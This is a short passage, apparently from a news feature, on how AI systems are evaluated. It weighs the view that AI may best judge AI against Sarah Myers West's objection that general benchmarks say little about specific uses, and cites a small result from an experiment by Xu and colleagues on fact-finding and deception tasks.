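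Jain and his colleague Joshua Jacob accept that AI alone may turn out to be the best judge of AI. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, objects instead that general benchmarks reveal little about specific uses. The results so far support her. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the best routing of unaided human answers added 1.6 points on fact-finding questions and nothing on any of the three deception tasks.
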